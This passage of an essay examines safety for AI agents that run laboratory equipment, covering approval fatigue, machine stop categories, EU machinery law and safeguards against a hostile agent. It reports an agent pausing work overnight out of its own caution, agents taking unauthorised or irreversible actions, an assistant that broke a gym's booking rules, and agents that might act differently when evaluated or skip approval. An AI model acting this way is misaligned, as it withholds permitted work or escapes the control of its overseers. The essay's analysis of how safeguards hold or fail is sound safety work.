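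At QuEra, by contrast, Claude often stopped to wait for confirmation before any action it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused all night because nobody was there to answer. These stops seem to have come from the model's own caution rather than from a rule about which actions needed approval. noze quotes the team's view that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

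Waiting for approval is sensible with a laser system worth $700,000, but it slowed the work. In one stretch of tuning, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours. At that pace, an eight-hour pause means about 180 fewer experiments. Many of the approvals may also have added little safety, since QuEra reports that the tuning procedure detected and reversed every setting that made the laser lose its frequency.

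QuEra also writes that people reviewed every step, but they can hardly have done so before each step ran, because the agent worked alone overnight. The more valuable review seems to have come from Evgeny Ostroumov, a laser specialist who more than once stopped the agent from pursuing ideas that looked right but weren't. Approving individual settings would not have caught these mistakes, because each setting could have been safe even if the idea behind it was wrong.

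The essay recommends that a person approve a procedure and a budget of materials in advance, and that the agent then ask only about meaningful departures from them. This would have suited both QuEra and Carnegie Mellon. But someone has to decide which departures count as meaningful before leaving the agent unattended.

### Too many requests

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning. The Health and Safety Executive found that a valve had stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up, overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare and broke one of them, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

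The operators had about five hours between the storm and the explosion, but they didn't work out what was wrong. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognize and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The regulator found that there were too many alarms, that the plant had prioritized them badly, and that the displays didn't help the operators understand the whole process.

EEMUA, the equipment users' association, first published its guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle in 1999. Under this guidance, an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes, but the operators at Milford Haven were getting about 25 times as many.

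Those rates are for alarms, and approving an experiment usually takes more thought than acknowledging an alarm. If QuEra's agent had requested approval for each of its 363 experiments, the requests would have come almost four times as often as EEMUA's comfortable rate, all night.

People can also learn to approve without thinking. Leveson and Turner describe how the Therac-25 often paused treatment for minor faults, and the operator could continue by pressing a single key, "P" for proceed. During the first accident in Tyler, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and incorrectly indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to such pauses and pressed the key. The patient had already received a massive overdose, and the machine fired again.

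Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. That rate could reflect either careful review or approval fatigue, though it is often taken as a sign of fatigue. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user might reject all 10 along with 60 others, while a careless user who rejects 70 at random would catch, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous requests. Both would have a 93% approval rate, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

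*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, found that new users of Claude Code let it run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting.

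That is a reasonable way to supervise a programmer, because someone who interrupts a minute late can usually restore the old code. With a pipette or a reactor, the same habit could lead to harm that can't be undone. The study doesn't show whether people behave differently when an action is physical, and there seem to be no published approval rates from laboratories.

### What an approver needs

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that having a person in the loop means little unless that person has the relevant evidence and enough time, understands the alternatives, and can refuse. The paper offers no data for this, but the accidents and pilots fit it well.

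The operator in Tyler had very little evidence because the screen was wrong, the message was cryptic, and neither the camera nor the intercom in the treatment room was working that day. In the VERID experiment, an approver who read the agent's program would have had no evidence of the blocked pipette tips.

*Safe-SDL* warns that a constant stream of information makes people less attentive, and it recommends showing them anomalies and decisions while hiding routine details. Such filtering would have helped at Milford Haven. But the software then determines what is routine, and the default tip height in VERID would almost certainly have looked routine.

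How much time an approver has depends on the process. At the University of Washington, the reaction can at most double the DNA in each cycle of heating and cooling. If a cycle took 90 seconds, a reply five minutes late would allow three more cycles. By contrast, a decision about QuEra's laser could wait until morning. Asking for approval can therefore be a good safeguard in one laboratory and useless in another, even if the approvers are equally careful.

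An approver also has to know what will happen if they refuse. Refusing to move a plate that is still in its rack changes nothing. But if a flask already holds two of three ingredients, refusing the third leaves a mixture that may keep reacting. The approver then has to choose between several actions, including doing nothing. Osprey's option to edit a step is useful here because it lets the approver change the step instead of only approving or rejecting it.

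A person's refusal can stop a run only if the software passes it to the robot's controller. The person also needs the authority to refuse. A graduate student who gets a message at 3 am may not feel entitled to stop a professor's experiment. The essay recommends that, before a run begins, an institution name the people who may interrupt it and the people who review departures from the procedure.

Even a well-equipped approver makes mistakes. The layers-of-protection example assumed that an operator misses 1 alarm in 10, and nothing suggests that people who approve an AI agent's requests do much better. Approval can reduce the risk of a dangerous action, but it doesn't replace physical safeguards such as a reactor's relief valve.

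### When an approval goes out of date

An approval applies to an action in particular circumstances, and those can change while the agent waits. Suppose a researcher agrees at 10 pm to add a dose to a well that holds 100 microlitres, but a robot jams and the dose doesn't go in until 6 am. If the well loses 2 microlitres an hour to evaporation, it holds only 84 by then and everything dissolved in it is about 19% more concentrated, so the command the researcher approved now produces a different experiment.

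The authorization tokens in the trapped-ion system are tied to the text of a command, so they would catch a changed dose but not a changed sample. Osprey has a similar limit. When it pauses for approval, it saves its complete software state and can later resume from the same point, but the sample and the accelerator keep changing in the meantime.

Equipment can also change after an action is approved. If someone replaces a pipetting head or moves a plate holder by a few millimetres, the approved action may cause a collision. Another program might also use the instrument before the action runs. Du and colleagues recommend that agents, control screens and scripts share one lock, so that only the program holding it can operate the instrument. The lock should record its owner, expire safely if that program fails, and let an operator revoke it. This prevents other programs from invalidating an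 approval, but evaporation can still do so.

Du and colleagues also write that a remembered approval must not replace the authorization record, which the system keeps separately. Suppose an agent has noted that an operator allowed it to open a shutter on Monday. On Tuesday, it might treat that note as permission to open the shutter again, even though another team's sample is now in the beam.

Some systems switch to a backup model during a run when the main one is unavailable. Du and colleagues recommend making the switch visible to the user or asking for approval first. This seems right, since someone who trusted one model with a procedure may know nothing about how the other handles errors.

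### Separate commands to arm and execute

Spacecraft operators have long sent commands they couldn't take back. For hazardous functions, such as firing an explosive bolt, they commonly use one command to arm the device and another to execute the action. More generally, NASA's software engineering requirements prohibit any single software event or action from setting off an identified hazard. The software must also check that the necessary conditions are met before executing a safety-critical command, and reject commands that arrive in the wrong order if that order could be dangerous.

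The first command arms the device, which changes something in the equipment, and the spacecraft reports the change. The operators can then check that they have armed the right device before they send the second command. If the first command was a slip, nothing irreversible has happened yet. With an "Are you sure?" window, the same person answers the same question again with no new information.

Some laboratory operations have a natural stopping point before the irreversible step. A robot can move a pipette tip to the right well and stop above it before dispensing, and a camera can show where the tip is. This helps only if moving the tip and dispensing remain separate decisions. If an agent writes both commands into one script, the robot will dispense regardless of what the camera shows.

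Requiring two commands also doesn't correct a false belief that both depend on. If the laboratory's records are wrong about what a beaker holds, an operator could arm the right pump and still add the wrong liquid. The pause between the commands takes time, so the method is better suited to dispensing into a stable solution than to responding to an emergency in a hot reactor.

### The dispute over AutoDNA

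Turner describes a disagreement over human approval and oversight of AutoDNA's experiments, citing a news report in *Nature* by Heidi Ledford. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist who wasn't part of the project, doubts that people oversee the system closely enough, because whoever starts an experiment can't follow it afterward. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replies that such a laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit steps for human authorization and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

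Chen and Lucks disagree less than they seem to. Chen accepts that people should authorize some steps, and Lucks mainly objects that nobody can keep track of the operation once it is running. The concern is fair because 江 reports that AutoDNA's software schedules several experiments at once, subject to their timing and other constraints. Anyone following along would have to keep several half-finished procedures in mind.

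AutoDNA checks the code for its instruments in a simulation before running it. The published demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals, and people interpreted some of the results. Most mistakes would have wasted reagents and time, so asking a person to approve every operation would have been hard to justify. The case for more approval steps rests mostly on what others might do with a system like this. Chen's reply describes safeguards that such a system would need, but the team has not tested them.

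In a commentary that accompanied the paper, James Zou distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity, which is protection against the deliberate misuse of biology. A simulation can catch an attempt to measure a sample that isn't in the instrument yet, but it can't determine whether anyone should run the experiment. Zou therefore wants laboratories to screen experiments before running them, and Turner adds that they should limit access and record who authorized the work.

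Screening whole experiments would require far fewer decisions than approving individual operations, so a person could give each decision proper attention. But AutoDNA's agents revise their plans in response to results. After a few rounds, the system could be running an experiment considerably different from the one a person approved, and someone would have to decide how large a change needs a new review.

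## What does it take to stop safely partway?

The laboratory may have to stop an experiment halfway if it has drifted too far from what someone approved or if a monitor has raised an alarm. Stopping a program usually just means ending it, but with a machine that is moving, heating or mixing, someone has to decide in advance how it will come to rest and what condition it will stay in. Robot engineers have long treated stopping as a function to design and test like any other.

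### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot maker's manual, summarizes them:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then power goes off | Off |
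| 2 | The machine brakes under control | On |

A category 0 stop works even if the controller has crashed, but nothing controls the machine as it comes to rest. A centrifuge at full speed keeps spinning for some time after the power goes off. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a manual for industrial drives, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts. If the controller still works, a category 1 stop can use the motor as a brake, which may stop a heavy part sooner.

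A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a robot arm can hold a beaker level and later continue from the same position. This suits a pause, but a fault could set the arm moving. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 as a response to danger. Some robots do stop this way when a person comes close, but a separate safety function cuts the power if the arm moves.

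*Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, distinguishes the two stops by what triggers them. A sensor triggers a protective stop when it detects a person, while a person triggers an emergency stop, typically by pressing a red button.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The emergency stop must also shut down connected equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. In a self-driving laboratory, stopping only the robot arm could leave a pump filling a flask that the arm was meant to remove. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, since they usually depend on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button.

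### How close may a person come?

Many laboratory robots work without fences. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers this situation. According to IDEC, an automation company, the revision replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application." This makes sense because even an arm too weak to bruise someone can spill acid on them. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* adds that the standard now explicitly covers the whole application and the robot's work cell, including the safeguards around it.

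The revision also divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, class I covers very weak robots, whose safety functions usually need only performance level b on a scale from a to e. All other robots face stricter requirements. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* also lists new cybersecurity requirements and notes that the standard's principles can be useful for robots outside its scope.

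IBF Solutions describes three ways for people and robots to share a space. A person can guide the arm by hand, the robot can limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone, or it can stop before contact. The third method, called speed and separation monitoring, requires a minimum distance between the person and the robot. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification whose content is now part of ISO 10218:

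*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

As an invented example, suppose a person and a robot are moving towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *S*h | How far the person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
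| *S*r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| *S*s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r | Margins for how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m |
| *S*p | Minimum distance | 1.09 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* notes that its approach speeds cover walking and reaching but not running, jumping or falling. If someone ran at 3 metres per second, the minimum distance would be 1.65 metres, and a robot set to stop at 1.09 metres would still be moving when the runner reached it.

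The reaction time has an even larger effect. Both the person and the robot keep moving until the robot starts to brake, so each extra second adds 2.6 metres to the minimum distance. If an AI model took two seconds longer to decide, that distance would be 6.29 metres. If it took 5.5 seconds, as Claude did to assess pictures of a pipetting step in *AEGIS*, the distance would be about 15 metres, which is more space than many laboratories have.

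Slowing the robot helps only if the reaction is fast. At 0.5 metres per second with the same braking force, the robot in the example would need 0.69 metres of separation. Two more seconds of reaction time would raise that to 4.89 metres, mostly because the person walks 3.2 metres in that time. A slow model therefore can't be the only thing that stops a robot near people. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross describe the monitoring as a job for observer systems outside the robot.

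### A model that halts a humanoid

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's supervising model for robots, stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Their post doesn't give the number of trials, the distance or the time the robot took to stop. The model's average error of 0.96 seconds measures how accurately it times events on video, not how quickly it reacts, so it shouldn't be used in the separation formula.

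Google's published person-detection test covers people within 1 metre. The robot in the example has to start reacting at 1.09 metres, so a person within 1 metre would already be too close. ER 2 scored 93.0% on this test. If all its errors were missed people and someone walked up to the robot once a day, the model would miss a person about every two weeks. A safety function at performance level b may have at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation, and most robots need a higher level.

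ER 2 also produces only text, according to Google DeepMind's description of the model. To stop the robot, it has to make a tool call that other software carries out. The camera, the model, any network between them, and the robot's software all have to work, and work fast enough.

The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) repeats Google's statement that stopping safely when someone comes too close is a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. That is true, but showing that a model can do this doesn't meet the requirement. A certified sensor, such as a laser scanner, still has to detect the person within a known time and stop the robot without waiting for the model. The robot must also stop if the sensor fails.

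The model can still reduce how often the scanner has to intervene. It might recognize that someone is about to reach for a plate, slow the arm early and put down an open beaker. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. The scanner is a valuable extra safeguard because the model's mistakes don't affect it.

### When switching off makes things worse

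For some processes, cutting the power removes the protection as well as the hazard. Suppose the 20-litre vessel in the earlier runaway example is stable at 30 °C, and someone presses a button that turns everything off, including the cooling pump. The vessel warms by less than 1 °C in the first minute, so the stop seems to have worked. After about 18 minutes, the vessel passes 60 °C, its point of no return.

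Stirring can matter as much as cooling. If the stirrer stops, hot spots may form, or unreacted ingredients may separate and then react all at once when it restarts.

A nuclear reactor is an extreme case because it still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel still produces 6 or 7% of the reactor's full heat output at first and about half a percent a day later. In a reactor designed for 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended after the earthquake. The tsunami then disabled the power supply for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

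Process engineers therefore decide what each part should do if it loses power. On a heated vessel, for example, springs might close the steam valve and open the cooling valve. Plants also have valves that release pressurized gas to a flare, where it burns, and these typically open if their actuators fail. A large plant may have to release the gas one section at a time because the flare couldn't handle all of it at once, so even an emergency shutdown can require steps in a set order.

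A category 0 stop could also make a robot drop a flask if its gripper needs power to stay closed. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that nothing a machine is holding falls when the power fails. A designer could meet this requirement with a gripper that a spring keeps closed.

Stopping can also ruin an experiment without endangering anyone. Many laboratory tests measure a colour that develops over time. If a robot stops after adding the reagent to 48 of 96 wells, the colour in those wells keeps developing. If it adds the reagent to the other wells an hour later, the two halves of the plate may no longer be comparable.

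### States that can wait

Some procedures have a planned holding state in which the material can wait without much harm. In the University of Washington pilot, for example, the DNA reaction is followed by a hold at 4 °C. At that temperature, the enzyme that copies the DNA is almost inactive and the DNA breaks down very slowly, so the researcher can usually collect the DNA hours later.

This state resembles a category 2 stop because the instrument has to stay on. Cutting the power as a precaution would let the sample warm up. The hold works only because the finished DNA keeps well in the cold. A half-mixed reaction that produces its own heat may have no comparable state, and laboratory staff need to know this before starting the reaction.

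Keeping equipment in a holding state can take active control. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that the laser in QuEra's pilot spontaneously jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times, and a recovery script restored it automatically each time. With only 43 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. But the script doesn't depend on the agent, so it can keep working if the connection to the agent is lost.

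### Cutting off the agent

An independent script has a drawback when someone wants everything to stop. In VERID, the agent submits a program, and a server executes it. Ending the agent's session prevents it from submitting another program but doesn't necessarily stop the one already running. The effect depends on which part of the chain someone stops:

| What someone stops | What may continue |
|---|---|
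| The agent | The script it has already submitted |
| The script | The command that the device is carrying out |
| The device's motors | A spinning rotor, a hot plate or a chemical reaction |

A laboratory that plans to stop an agent by revoking its access also needs a way to stop the scripts and the equipment. Carnegie Mellon's test of the Model Hardware Standard did not show what would happen to a script if someone pressed the emergency stop halfway through, because the stop was active before the run began.

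The opposite problem arises if the agent crashes while a device is waiting for its next command. For remote-controlled mobile machines, the Machinery Regulation requires an automatic stop if no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time. This rule works well for a robot that carries samples down a corridor, because standing still there is usually safe, but a reactor that turned off its cooling whenever it lost contact with the agent would be much less safe.

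The regulation's general rule is more flexible. Losing or regaining power or the network connection must not create a hazardous situation, and the designer has to work out what that means for each machine. A machine that has already received a stop command must still be able to stop.

### Checking before a restart

Under the Machinery Regulation, restarting a machine after a stop normally requires a deliberate action, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this doesn't create a hazard. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* explains that a robot with separation monitoring can continue along its path once the person has moved away. ER 2 resumed its work in a similar way.

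An automatic restart is reasonable if a person's presence was the only problem. But someone who came close enough to stop the robot may have removed a plate or put down a bottle in the arm's path. The separation sensor detects when the person has left but doesn't detect whether anything has moved. If the robot continues with its old plan, it may pour a reagent where the plate used to be.

A stop during a dispense leaves a different uncertainty, because the well may have received any fraction of its dose. Before the robot repeats or skips that well, someone has to find out how much it received, perhaps by weighing the plate or looking at the tip. ER 2 might help with such checks, but it was poor at judging how far along a task was.

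The regulation also requires that, before a restart, operators be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine has to give a warning first, with enough time for people to leave or prevent the start. According to ANSI, ISO 10218 also calls for a mode selector that people can lock, for example with a key. A technician working on a robot can then keep it out of automatic mode, even if an agent sends it a command.

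### What EU law will require from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction moved this date from 14 January. Some announcements still give the old date, including one by Cyprus's labour inspectorate, reported in October in CNA's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026). In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027, but IBF Solutions' list of amendments up to July 2026 includes no such delay.

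The regulation also has requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. More generally, neither a machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard.

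It is unclear whether a language-model agent counts as self-evolving. The model may stay the same throughout an experiment while constantly writing new procedures, and the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include the term.

The regulation requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform the safety functions by itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving orders. The supervisor may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position and state, and the machine may not operate without this supervision. A laboratory that used an agent or a remote operator to direct its mobile robots would still need robots that avoid people on their own.

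In July 2026, the European Union changed its rules so that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers two separate assessments, and that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Machines with AI safety components must meet the regulation's general safety requirements from January 2027, but the more detailed AI requirements may come up to a year and a half later.

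The regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in a laboratory. A rig for a single series of experiments could qualify, but a commercial robot arm sold for general use probably wouldn't.

The regulation also treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole, and it treats anyone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. A laboratory that permanently connects an arm, a liquid handler and an incubator under one agent could therefore become the manufacturer of the combined machine, responsible for showing that all of it can stop safely.

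## Do these protections hold against an agent that works against them?

Engineers developed interlocks, relief valves and emergency stops mainly because parts wear out and people make mistakes. They usually estimate how often a valve will stick by accident and don't consider whether someone might jam it on purpose. AI control also has to allow for an agent that works against its own safeguards. Some protections are much less useful against such an agent, while others work as well as they do against accidents.

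### When layers fail together

The layers-of-protection calculation is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If they do, two layers that each fail 1 time in 100 when needed would both fail 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose one in ten of each layer's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a power cut. This shared cause occurs 1 time in 1,000, so the chance that both layers fail is

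0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. That is eleven times worse than the simple multiplication suggests, even though each layer still works 99 times in 100. A third layer with the same weakness barely helps:

| How the layers fail | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One failure in ten disables every layer | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 1,000 |
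| Every failure disables every layer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A shared cause of failure doesn't have to be deliberate. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, describes the concern that a software fault could disable several systems at once if they use identical components. For example, a second computer running the same program protects against hardware failure but not against a bug in the program.

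O'Brien (2023) points out in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* that risk assessments treat a plant's interlocks, alarms and safety functions as independent, although a single attack can compromise several of them.

A deliberate attack also makes the original figures irrelevant. The 1 in 100 measures how often a layer happens to be broken when the plant needs it, not how well the layer withstands someone trying to disable it. If one password protects both layers and an intruder has an even chance of getting it, both layers fail in half of all attempts. The intruder can also choose when to cause the dangerous fault, so the usual estimate of 0.1 faults a year no longer applies either.

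In 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which was supposed to work if normal control failed. According to Chemical Processing's *Why Cybersecurity Belongs in Every Process Hazard Analysis*, the attack caused that system to shut the plant down. The outcome was fairly harmless, apparently because the attackers made a mistake.

### A filter built for honest mistakes

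At Duke University, a safety filter checks an agent's scripts before they reach the trapped-ion equipment. Wang and colleagues designed it for an agent that has no bad intentions but may reason poorly or pick up misleading text from a log, not for a hostile agent. When they tested the filter with adversarial scripts, they found limits to its protection. The question also matters outside tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes AI developers' reports in 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

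The Duke team kept two especially hazardous devices away from the agent. The oven that supplies atoms for the trap runs from a separate power supply outside the main control system, and the agent has no connection to it. The valve on the gas doser, which lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, is in the simulator's list of operations, but the filter rejects any script that uses it.

Filtering the doser and withholding the oven differ little when an agent makes honest mistakes. Against a hostile agent, the doser is only as safe as the filter, while the oven's safety doesn't depend on the filter. The oven would lose this protection if someone later connected its power supply to a computer the agent could use. Withholding the oven also means that someone has to be there to reload the trap if it loses its ions overnight.

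### Safeguards without a software path

Process plants already have to defend against human intruders, some of whom now use AI to attack industrial controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). One defense is a safeguard that no computer can switch off.

Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a review of the possible accidents in a plant's hazard analysis. For each accident, the reviewers ask whether someone who had taken over the control system could cause it and disable every safeguard against it. If so, the plant needs either stronger computer security or a safeguard that doesn't use software. Relief valves, check valves (which let fluid flow in only one direction) and mechanical devices that stop a machine from spinning too fast all qualify. Programmable safety systems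 generally don't, and neither do operators who respond to alarms, since those alarms come through the computers.

The review sets a security level from 1 to 4, based on how bad the accident would be. A security level is a set of requirements, whereas a safety integrity level is a failure probability. Using requirements seems sensible, since nobody has a reliable figure for how often an intruder will try and succeed.

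In Marszal's example, a reactor removes impurities from a chemical by reacting them with hydrogen. A controller adds cool hydrogen between the layers of catalyst, and if that flow stops, the reaction can run away and melt the vessel. The plant has two alarms and an automatic shutdown, but all three depend on computers. If the worst outcome is a fire that might kill one person, the plant needs security level 2, which it can reach with ordinary measures. If the worst outcome is a toxic cloud that might kill several people outside the plant, the plant needs level 4, which most plants could reach only through difficult and expensive changes.

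A relief valve couldn't prevent this runaway. A stronger vessel couldn't either, because there is no limit to how hot the reaction might get. Marszal's solution is to copy the automatic shutdown in simple electrical hardware, which an intruder can't reprogram because it contains no program. A second temperature sensor sends its reading as an electric current to a relay. If the reading is too high, the relay cuts the power to the shutdown valve, which closes.

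The duplicate circuit is independent of the computers, but it gives much less protection against wear. Its sensor sits in the same sleeve as the first one, and both circuits appear to close the same valve, so a jammed valve would defeat both.

Engineers can also limit what the equipment can physically do. In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, Lampe and Gold (2025) ask them to consider how far a quantity such as temperature can safely move, how far the equipment can push it, and how much the vessel can withstand.

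The heated vessel in the earlier safety-filter example had a limit of 80 °C, and at that temperature it loses 0.6 °C per minute. If its heater can add at most 0.6 °C per minute, no command from the agent can take the vessel past 80 °C, as long as no reaction adds heat. But that heater would need about three hours to warm the vessel from 20 to 70 °C, while one that adds 3 °C per minute would need about 18 minutes.

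Keeping only small quantities of hazardous material limits the damage in a similar way, because a flask can't release more solvent than someone has put into it. The test reactor at T2 Laboratories had about one nine-thousandth the volume of the reactor that later exploded. A runaway reaction in the test reactor could still have injured the person using it, but it probably wouldn't have injured anyone at the neighbouring businesses.

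A manual switch lets a person cut the power to a pump even if the agent controls every computer in the room. But someone has to be nearby and know whether stopping the pump is safe. Running everything by hand for long is harder still. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) reports a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

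### What CISA and its partners advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on AI in industrial control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries wrote it for operators of essential services such as power and water, not for laboratories.

The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because they may be unreliable and can make up information. It describes small predictive models that run close to the machines, for example to detect unusual readings. Language models typically work further away, in business systems, often on data exported from the plant. An agent that operates a robot arm is therefore well outside these typical uses.

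CISA recommends that a plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A laboratory could do this with an agent that only analyses results. An agent that runs a liquid handler has to send commands, so the laboratory can at best restrict the connection, as the gateway at the Advanced Photon Source is meant to do.

Where AI controls equipment, CISA advises keeping a person involved, since a problem can get worse before operators notice it. CISA also recommends having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should keep up their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses.

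In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries published broader guidance on AI agents. They recommend that organizations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and classify agents' actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. They also recommend that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

QuEra's pilot let Claude decide whether to ask, and Claude was, if anything, too cautious. An agent working against its operators could choose not to ask.

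The May guidance also warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. *Safe-SDL* requires an incident-free record before granting an agent more autonomy. If the agent behaves well only while a person is watching, that record is almost no evidence of how it will behave alone.

### A harmful request carried out safely

A laboratory can make something harmful even when all its equipment works correctly. An interlock checks whether a centrifuge lid is closed, but it doesn't check what the sample is for. The danger may come from the person making the request, in which case an agent that follows instructions faithfully helps cause the harm. In biology, preventing this kind of misuse falls under biosecurity rather than operational safety.

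Suppliers and laboratories try to prevent misuse mainly by screening customers and orders. They can check who a customer is and whether that customer has a legitimate use for an order. Many companies that make DNA also compare requested sequences with databases of dangerous ones and have a specialist look at any match. The law restricts who may have some hazardous chemicals and organisms, and requires records of where they go.

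These checks may work less well when agents run the laboratory. In an ordinary laboratory, someone without practical skills needs help from a person who has them, and that person may ask what the work is for. An automated laboratory supplies much of that skill. Turner argues that this could open useful research to more people but also lower the barriers to dangerous work.

A supplier can screen only what someone orders. AutoDNA synthesizes DNA itself, so a laboratory like it would also need its own screening. The model's refusals are a weak substitute for screening, because models in RoboHarm refused much less often when they controlled a robot.

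Turner wants evaluations to test what people can do with the complete system, including whether screening detects risky experiments and classifies them correctly before they run. The agents in these tests would need to be able to act as well as write text. Turner points to work on this by RAND, an American research institute.

It is still unclear how much an agent-run laboratory would help someone with harmful aims. Turner notes that the AutoDNA paper neither shows that a novice could use the system for dangerous biological work nor measures how much it would help one. The case for screening therefore rests more on how severe the harm could be and where the technology seems to be heading than on demonstrated misuse.

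### Are accidents the larger risk?

Laboratories should arguably worry more, currently, about agents that misunderstand the physical world than about hostile ones. The published problems at Genentech and in the VERID experiment were foam and blocked pipette tips, and neither account describes an agent trying to cause damage.

The experiment at Duke supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues listed the advice that people had to give the agent while it was cancelling magnetic interference, and the agent's failures were all errors of scientific judgement, which a relief valve would not prevent. For example, it fitted a standard decay curve to a signal that had fallen and then risen again. The team suspects that the agent's conversation history kept reinforcing its initial approach, and plans to add a supervising agent that keeps track of the goal and doesn't run any hardware.

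Agents can also break rules without meaning any harm. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated this as an example of an agent finding a shortcut that achieves the stated goal but conflicts with what the user wanted.

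Anthropic gives a similar explanation for its own 2026 incidents. Its preliminary investigation points to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal, and to reasoning that may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. The company also blames a misconfigured test environment and says it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

This evidence supports giving priority to accidents but is far from conclusive. Only a few laboratories have published results, and they chose what to report. A reckless agent can also be as dangerous to a reactor as a hostile one, so in either case the reactor needs a limit that the agent can't remove.

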